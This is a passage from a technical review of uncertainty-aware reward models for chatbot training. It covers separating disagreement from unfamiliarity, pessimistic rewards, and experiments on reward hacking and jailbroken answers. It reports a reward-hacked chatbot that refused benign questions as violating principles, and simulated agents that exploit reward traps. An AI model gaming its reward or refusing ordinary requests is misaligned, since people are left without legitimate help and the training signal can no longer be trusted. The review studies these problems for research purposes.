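The flipped labels are also a poor stand-in for contested preferences. Sun and colleagues reversed labels at random throughout the training set, so every pair became equally noisy. Real disagreement affects some pairs much more than others, and a model has to recognise the contested pairs from their text. In Saravanan and colleagues' terms, random reversals create no persistent disagreement, only the variation that would appear if everyone shared the same tastes and chose carelessly. Sun and colleagues also used a separate model for each level of noise, whereas a developer needs one model that can distinguish between pairs.

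The missing comparison would have taken little extra work, because PURM's training data includes HelpSteer2, whose individual annotations Zhang and colleagues had already examined. Contested pairs held out from HelpSteer2 could have served as the familiar, contested cases, and mathematics problems with definite answers as the unfamiliar, agreed ones. If PURM's uncertainty score were equally high for both, that would have shown that it does not distinguish contested preferences from unfamiliar inputs.

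### Why two scores rise together

Having two scores does not guarantee separation, because researchers often calculate both from the same predictions. Suppose two reward models always differ by 2 points in the lead they give the first answer. The table splits the variance of a vote into an aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p), and an epistemic part, the variance of p between the models:

| Average lead | Predictions | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
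|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.73 and 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.053 |

The spread of the lead across the models is the same in every row, but the epistemic score in the last row is more than a hundred times that in the first. The sigmoid is steep near 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1, so the same difference in leads changes the predicted probability more when the lead is small. An evenly contested pair can therefore get a higher epistemic score than an unfamiliar pair for which all the models happen to score the same answer higher. Measuring the spread of the lead instead of the spread of the probability would remove this particular effect.

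The two scores are strongly correlated in practice. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) measured their rank correlation for four standard methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 on restaurant reviews and from 0.76 to 0.82 on factual questions with several valid answers. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark outside reward modelling (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which found that the two estimates were often strongly correlated across many methods and shared most of their variance.

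A high correlation would not matter if each score still identified its own kind of input. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* tests this on photographs of facial expressions, and comes closest among these experiments to a four-cell test. Ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, so the researchers knew which faces were ambiguous. They made unfamiliar inputs by corrupting the photographs with noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. They computed the two scores by applying the entropy decomposition to an ensemble of five image models. For comparison, they took one score from a separate model trained directly on the vote shares.

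The results below are AUROCs:

| Score | Finding ambiguous faces | Finding corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.861 | 0.599 |
| Model trained on vote shares | 0.910 | 0.526 |

Each of the ensemble's two scores was slightly better than the other at its intended task. But the epistemic score, which was supposed to detect corrupted photographs, was much better at finding ambiguous faces. This is partly because mild distortions hardly change a picture. At the highest severity, the epistemic score reached an average of 0.699 on five main types of corruption. It reached 0.754 on 176 images that did not show a face. Both figures are still below the 0.861 it reached on ambiguous faces.

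The decisive comparison is between ambiguous familiar faces and corrupted photographs. A randomly chosen corrupted photograph had a higher epistemic score than a randomly chosen ambiguous face only 42% of the time, so the score ranked the pair incorrectly more often than not. When the researchers set the threshold to reject 70% of corrupted photographs, they kept 18% of the ambiguous faces. They present this as an improvement on using a single model's confidence, which kept 9.8%. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept about 30% of the ambiguous faces.

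Training the ensemble's members on the majority label for each face may have contributed to this. When ten votes are almost evenly divided, the majority label is nearly random, and five models that each learn to predict it confidently can easily disagree. Reward models trained on majority labels can have the same problem.

The model trained on vote shares behaved as the four-cell test requires of a disagreement score. It identified ambiguous faces at least as well as the ensemble and barely responded to corruption. The researchers treat its score of 0.526 as a weakness because the model cannot detect unfamiliar images by itself. But it would be a better source for the disagreement score than the ensemble if it were combined with a good detector of unfamiliar images.

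The ensemble did not work as that detector, and substitutes that need less compute may do worse. When the researchers varied only the last layer of a frozen network, the epistemic score did not respond to corruption. Multi-head reward models similarly vary only the heads on top of a frozen language model.

Corrupted photographs complicate the test because the ten votes were cast on the original picture. People might disagree more about a heavily blurred face, so a rise in the aleatoric score could be correct. A reward-model version of the test would need new votes on the unfamiliar pairs for the same reason, since Georgian speakers may not disagree about necklaces in the same way English speakers do.

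### Training each score on its own signal

If the problem comes from calculating both scores from the same predictions, one remedy is to train each on different information. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues do this in a model that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses these to predict the overall rating. For each concept, the model outputs a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The size of the set represents epistemic uncertainty, and a separate output represents how much people disagree.

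A frozen language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and three small networks read different projections of that list:

1. One predicts the concept itself, which sets the centre of the credal set.
2. One predicts the size of the set. Its target is the error in the concept prediction, and an extra penalty keeps the set close to a default size.
3. One predicts the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators call the service positive and two cannot tell, the target is 0.67 in natural-logarithm units.

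Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the network that predicts size receives no gradient, the signal used to adjust it in training, from the annotators' disagreement, and that the network that predicts disagreement receives none from the errors. Their outputs could still be correlated, since both networks read text features from the same frozen model and the things they learn to predict may be related.

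On the restaurant reviews, the correlation between the disagreement and epistemic scores fell to 0.05. The disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.41 for the best standard method. The epistemic score's correlation with errors rose less, from 0.28 to 0.35. On the factual questions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.07. The disagreement score had a correlation of 0.45 with true ambiguity, compared with 0.25 for a deep ensemble.

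The most informative experiment removed the annotators' disagreement from training. The two scores stayed almost uncorrelated, at 0.08, but the disagreement score's match with real disagreement fell from 0.74 to 0.28. Low correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores are correct, since random scores would also be uncorrelated.

Zero correlation is also not always the right target. If topics that divide people are also rare in the training data, correct scores for disagreement and unfamiliarity will rise together. The four-cell test avoids this problem by using equal numbers of each kind of pair, which makes the two factors uncorrelated.

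Mukherjee and colleagues divided 500 factual questions into four groups by whether each score was high or low. A standard method, semantic entropy, put 79% of them in the groups where both scores were low or both were high. The new model's groups contained between 118 and 136 questions each, but any two unrelated scores, divided near their medians, would also fill four groups about equally. Accuracy within the groups is more informative. It was 66% where only the epistemic score was high and 83% where only the disagreement score was high, which suggests that the epistemic score identified gaps in knowledge. Unexpectedly, accuracy was only 76% where both scores were low, although those questions should have been the easiest.

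Training an epistemic score on the reward model's errors would work less well for preferences, because even a perfect prediction is further from individual votes when people disagree. If people split evenly on a pair, a perfect prediction of 0.5 is 0.5 away from every vote, whereas if they split 95 to 5, a perfect prediction of 0.95 is only 0.095 away on average. The network would therefore learn to output high epistemic uncertainty for contested pairs even if the reward model had nothing left to learn about them. With several votes per pair, a developer could instead use the distance between the prediction and the vote share, after subtracting the part caused by having few voters.

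Errors on the training data also provide little information about text unlike it. A Georgian prompt would get a high score only if it resembled training examples that the model got wrong.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) also use an ensemble, measuring epistemic uncertainty by the variance between five prediction heads. A separate output, trained on annotators' disagreement, gives a disagreement score. They propose accepting a prediction if both scores are low, collecting data if only the epistemic score is high, asking a person if only the disagreement score is high, and abstaining if both are high. With a small language model, the disagreement score's correlation with real disagreement was 0.74 on restaurant reviews but only 0.41 on hate speech and 0.18 on emotions. They argue that the two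 scores cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. But the epistemic score is still a variance of probabilities, so it can rise when those probabilities are near 0.5, as it did for the two reward models above.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures disagreement directly instead of predicting it, by collecting several human ratings for every action in each situation. This would be impractical for a chatbot, because training keeps generating new answers that nobody has rated.

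### Too few votes or an unfamiliar input

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a reward model called the "credal disjoint-head model". It separately learns the population's average preference and an approximate measure of how much preferences vary. Each has its own gradient path, so training one does not directly adjust the other.

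The paper's abstract describes three tests but gives no figures for them. On synthetic data with known true values, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than a baseline did, and recovered aleatoric uncertainty about as well. On a subset of HelpSteer3 where annotators disagreed, the model's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were less correlated than the baseline's, which were strongly correlated. The third test, a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, used a rule for deciding whether to "collect more annotators" for an item or "preserve disagreement" about it. The rule's decisions went in the predicted direction.

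The synthetic test is the strongest of these because it compares the scores with the true values, although only for data that follows the researchers' assumptions. The HelpSteer3 result has the same weakness as the restaurant review result, since a lower correlation does not show that either estimate is correct.

The rule is useful, but it doesn't test whether an input is unfamiliar. Suppose one pair has two votes, split one to one, and another has a hundred, split fifty to fifty. If every vote share was equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of the true share is about 22 percentage points for the first pair and 5 for the second. More annotators would help narrow the estimate for the first pair, while the second is already clearly contested. The number of votes is enough to distinguish these pairs, even if the reward model has learned nothing about their content.

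Unfamiliarity depends on how a pair relates to the rest of the training data. The reward model can predict the population's split quite well for a pair with a single vote if that pair resembles thousands of others. If the only Georgian pair in the data has a hundred votes, its own split is well known, but the model has little basis for judging the next Georgian prompt. More votes on that pair would not help, but comparisons on many other Georgian prompts would.

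The distinction between contested preferences and unfamiliar inputs matters most when the reward model scores new answers during a chatbot's training. None of those answers has any votes, so a rule based on how thoroughly people have labelled an item would treat them all alike. The abstract doesn't mention a test on kinds of input left out of the training data. Researchers could build one by withholding a language or subject in HelpSteer3 from training, then comparing withheld pairs that people agree on with the remaining pairs that people disagree on.

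## What happens when a model is trained against these rewards

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so a developer with a distributional reward model has to reduce each distribution to a single reward. Using the mean discards the spread. Most methods instead use a pessimistic reward, which falls further below the mean as the distribution widens. When a distribution is wide because people disagree, the way it is reduced determines whose preferences the chatbot will follow.

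### Penalties and quantiles

The most direct method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the mean. Another method uses a low quantile, such as the 1% quantile, which the reward has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation d,

1% quantile = m − 2.33d

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
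| B | 1.5 | 1 | −0.83 |

B has a higher mean than A but a lower 1% quantile. The order reverses at about the 27% quantile, so even mild caution would change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

For a Gaussian, using a low quantile as the reward is the same as penalizing the standard deviation, but not for distributions of other shapes. In the earlier example, 90% of people would rate an answer 8, and 10% would find it offensive and rate it 1. The 5% quantile of these ratings is 1 and the 20% quantile is 8, so a developer who chose the 20% quantile would ignore the people who were offended.

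### The exponential average

Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new chatbot's distribution of answers and the original's. Their formula is

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average is over the reward distribution for one answer.

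The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest sum of average reward and penalty that the adversary can achieve. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability toward low rewards. As β grows, the penalty allows less change and the pessimistic reward approaches the mean, while as β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the pessimistic reward approaches the lowest possible reward.

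For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the multiplication adds −r/β to the exponent of the density. Completing the square gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) − r/β = −(r − μ + σ²/β)²/(2σ²) − μ/β + σ²/(2β²)

The first term on the right belongs to a Gaussian of the same width with its mean at μ − σ²/β, so its density still adds up to 1. The average of e^(−r/β) is therefore e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

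pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 0.5, answer A gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and answer B gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so A wins. With β = 1, A gets 0.98 and B gets 1, so B wins by 0.02.

This form is risky for a reward model trained only on votes, because votes don't determine the scale of the rewards on each prompt. With β = 1, doubling both means and both standard deviations changes the pessimistic rewards to 1.92 for A and 1 for B, which reverses their order. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem, and so does a Gaussian quantile, since it is equivalent to such a penalty.

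Several older rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the formula. Averaging the members corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a very small one. Subtracting a tunable multiple of the variance corresponds to the Gaussian case. Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2β) as a principled value for that multiple, so developers would not have to tune it. But this value depends on using the same β for the adversary and the chatbot, which they do for simplicity and acknowledge is not necessary. They also use a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the reward to μ + σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case. The argument for lowering a reward under uncertainty therefore depends on wanting protection against the worst case, and the mathematics alone does not establish it.

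The Gaussian shortcut can be badly inaccurate when scores form two groups. Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exponential average | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the shortcut gives a reward far below the lowest score of any member. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault but still recommend the shortcut as a default, because small ensembles estimate the finer details of a distribution poorly. With five members, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%. Their paper contains no experiments, so it does not show whether the formula reduces reward hacking in practice.

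The result also depends on which variance goes into the formula. In the first section's example of ratings split between 3 and 7, the mean was 5 and the total variance was 5.25, of which 0.25 was epistemic. With β = 1, subtracting half the total variance gives a reward of 2.4, while subtracting half the epistemic variance gives 4.9.

### Scoring jailbroken answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe answer to each prompt with a jailbroken one, and counted how often a reward model scored the jailbroken answer higher. They also measured how often it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts:

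| Training labels | Reward model | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

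Using the categorical model's quantile gave a rate of 13.4%, roughly half the standard model's 25.1%. The improvement came from the quantile, because both distributional models did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the means instead. Using the quantile did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness, but it reduced the mean-and-variance model's by two percentage points.

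The researchers scored a fixed set of answers and did not train a chatbot on the rewards. During training, a chatbot could find harmful answers that receive a high mean and a narrow distribution, and a fixed set would not reveal them.

It is also unclear why the harmful answer should have the wider distribution. Annotators who judge harmlessness prefer the refusal, and those who judge helpfulness prefer the instructions, so both answers are contested. If the model had given the refusal the wider distribution, the quantile would have favoured the jailbreak. The results suggest that the harmful answers usually had lower tails, but jailbreak prompts are often strangely worded, so some of the width could come from unfamiliar text instead of the conflict between the two objectives.

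### Training judged by another reward model

Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward for each answer was its PURM mean minus a multiple of its overlap with other answers. They trained the reward models under test on half of their preference data and a separate reward model on the other half. They used the separate model's scores as a stand-in for the true quality of the answers.

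By this measure, reward hacking began after about 1,500 steps with a standard Bradley–Terry model. An ensemble of five such models delayed it slightly. PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached the highest score.

With no penalty, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model, so most of the gain came from the penalty. With a penalty multiplier of 100, ten times the moderate setting also tested, the chatbot failed to learn a stable strategy.

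In one example of the hacking, the chatbot trained with the standard reward model declared that a question about how much alcohol a person can drink per day violated "fundamental principles of personal responsibility". In another, it condemned a question about how to get free clothes. The chatbot trained with PURM answered both questions.

The judge in this experiment is a weak substitute for people because it learned from the same datasets as the reward models under test and probably shares some of their biases. If annotators favoured long answers in both halves of the data, a chatbot that padded its answers would appear to improve. It is also unclear why PURM succeeded, because its overlap score exempts answers with unusually high means from most of the penalty.

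*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports gains for its two-threshold models in PPO and in best-of-n selection, where a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The chatbot was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the reward models were trained on MultiPref. UltraRM-13b, an existing reward model, evaluated the results on 500 held-out prompts.

In best-of-n selection, all the two-threshold models beat the Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models, and the version with labels from Skywork did best. Answers selected by a lower quantile of a two-threshold model's distribution received higher scores from the judge. In PPO, the two-threshold models stayed stable, while the ordinary Gaussian model and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels quickly deteriorated. The paper does not report a similarly rapid decline for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, which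 has no variance. Keeping the vote shares may therefore protect against reward hacking more than adding a standard deviation does.

As with the benchmark results, the two-threshold models' lead could come from the extra information in their labels. The gain from lower quantiles is better evidence that the learned spread is useful, because it comes from using the same distribution differently. But that spread partly reflects how hard it is to predict the labelling model's verdict from the text, so using a lower quantile may have steered selection away from answers whose verdicts the reward model predicted poorly.

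UltraRM-13b and the judge in the PURM experiment both give each answer a single score, so neither can measure whether a chatbot serves people with different preferences. An answer that half of all users disliked would still count as a success if the judge scored it highly.

### Why a penalty can help without separating the causes

Choosing the answer with the highest score tends to favor answers the reward model has overestimated. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores contain random errors. An answer's expected quality is then its score divided by one plus the variance of its error. An answer that scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected quality of 2/1.25 = 1.6. One that scores 2.2, with an error standard deviation of 1.5, has an expected quality of 2.2/3.25 = 0.68.

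The first answer is the better choice whether the second answer's larger error comes from unfamiliar text or careless labels. Penalizing uncertainty can therefore improve selection even if the uncertainty score mixes the two causes. The penalty can also raise the judge's scores by steering the chatbot away from contested answers, if the judge happens to rate those answers lower. Better results after adding a penalty therefore show that the uncertainty score contains useful information, but not which kind of uncertainty it measures.

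A penalty can help without identifying unreliable answers. If the standard deviation rises steadily with the mean, subtracting a multiple of it mostly shrinks the differences between rewards. Halving these differences has the same effect on the training objective as doubling β, which keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour and can delay reward hacking. PURM's higher peak score suggests that it did more than slow training, but neither PPO experiment isolates the effect of shrinking the differences. A useful control would shuffle the penalties among answers with similar means. Any benefit that remained could not have come from identifying which individual answers were uncertain.

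To test whether the reward model separates disagreement from epistemic uncertainty, researchers could train one chatbot with a penalty for disagreement, another with a penalty for epistemic uncertainty and a third with both, keeping the average penalty the same. People would then need to judge the answers to contested and unfamiliar prompts separately. If the separation works, the penalty for epistemic uncertainty should mainly improve answers to the unfamiliar prompts, with little effect on the contested ones.

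### Discounting from two sources

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD) comes closer to this design, although it studies simple simulated agents instead of chatbots. An agent moves through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps, which give the agent 4 points but count against it under a hidden true reward. Five estimators predict the value of each action, and three simulated annotators rate it. The agent scores an action as

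score = mean value / (1 + λ(0.5 × disagreement among estimators + 0.5 × spread among annotators))

where λ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose λ is 2 and a trap has a mean value of 4, a disagreement of 1 and an annotator spread of 3. Its score is 4/5 = 0.8. A safe action with a mean value of 2, a disagreement of 0.2 and no annotator spread scores 2/1.2 = 1.67, so the agent chooses the safe action.

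The paper proves that dividing by the uncertainty penalizes uncertain actions only when their mean values are positive. If both actions above had negative values, −4 and −2, their scores would be −0.8 and −1.67, and the agent would prefer the worse and less certain one. The formula is therefore hard to apply to reward models, because adding a constant to all their scores can change the scores' signs without changing any predicted vote.

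On the smallest grid, the paper also tests each source of uncertainty alone:

| Uncertainty used in the discount | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary agent | 16.2 |
| Spread among annotators | 9 |
| Disagreement among estimators | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

An agent that measured both but did not use them to discount its scores still visited traps 13.5 times. On the largest grid, the full method visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the 4,290 visits by a standard deep-learning agent.

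The comparison suggests that the two sources contribute different information. This is plausible because the estimators can converge on a misleading reward after encountering it often enough, while disagreement among annotators still lowers that reward. But removing either source also shrinks the total discount, which could explain part of the difference.

A more basic problem is that the simulated annotators disagree at the traps by design. One gives stable ratings close to the true penalty, another finds the traps moderately appealing, and the third rates them erratically. No square is both good and controversial, so avoiding disagreement is always right. The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree, and the test builds that assumption into its environment. The method also adds both sources of uncertainty into one discount, so it does not treat a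 contested action differently from an unfamiliar one.

The reported figures also warrant caution because some of them conflict. The paper defines the alignment gap as the difference between the reward an agent observes and its true reward. It reports a gap of 3.2 for the full method, but the averages in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, imply a gap of 13.1. That would be 83% smaller than the ordinary agent's gap of 77.6, not 95.9% smaller as the paper claims. A second table also gives different counts of trap visits for the largest grid, 10 for the full method and 141 for the ordinary agent, although both tables describe the final 100 episodes.

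The paper also tests UARD on two simulated walking robots. On one of them, standard agents reached returns of about 350, while UARD stayed near 110. The paper associates returns near 110 with stable walking and interprets the higher ones as exploitation of the simulator. UARD's lower return is consistent with that interpretation, but it could also mean that the agent learned less.

### Whether to penalise contested answers

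The case for a penalty is strongest when an answer scores very low on one objective. An article on tools for cutting down a stop sign may be very helpful but unacceptably harmful, and a developer may not want the helpfulness to make up for the harm. If the data records which objective each annotator used, the developer can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend the low quantile partly for cases without such records, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

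The same penalty can make a chatbot bland. Suppose half of all people rate a long answer about necklaces 9 and a short one 3, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone rates a vague answer of middling length 5. The long and short answers each have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, so their Gaussian 1% quantile is about −1. The vague answer's quantile is 5 because its ratings don't vary, so it gets the highest reward, even though everyone would have rated an answer of their preferred length 9.

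A penalty can also override a minority's preference. In the college admissions example, including information about the Pell Grant was worth −1 to 80% of customers and +10 to the rest, compared with 0 for leaving it out. The average, 1.2, favours including it. But the variance is 19.4, so with β = 1 the Gaussian formula gives −8.5, even though nobody values the information below −1. The formula treats the large benefit to low-income students as a risk. The exponential average calculated directly from the actual values is −0.78, which also favours leaving the information out.

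Changing where each person's zero is set reverses this result, even though the preferences stay the same. Suppose including the information is worth 0 to everyone, and leaving it out is worth +1 to 80% of customers and −10 to the rest. Each person's gain or loss from the information is unchanged, and so is every vote. But the 1% quantile for leaving it out is now −10, so a pessimistic reward favours including it. Pessimism can therefore protect a minority or override it, depending on where each person's zero is set, which can't be determined from votes.

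### Keeping more than one answer

A mixture of chatbots, one for each reward function, avoids the need for a single compromise. Halpern and colleagues suggest different ways of using these chatbots for different tasks. Showing several answers or a consensus suits open-ended advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming, while letting the user choose suits personal assistants. Random sampling suits creative work, where it keeps answers varied over many requests.

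In the necklace example, people would rate randomly sampled answers 6 on average, and letting them choose would raise this to 9. Showing both answers would also let everyone find the one they prefer, but they would have more to read.

These methods are less attractive for dangerous requests. If chatbots with 90% of the weight refuse and the rest comply, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. Letting users choose the chatbot would be even easier to abuse. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a common standard on topics such as safety, and say that creative uses must offer variety while respecting safety constraints. They favour a small set of reward functions partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

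Developers who use a mixture still need to be cautious about unfamiliar inputs. They could train several versions of each function and penalise a chatbot where versions of the function it is trained against disagree. This would not penalise disagreement between different functions, so training could preserve both the long and short answers about necklaces.
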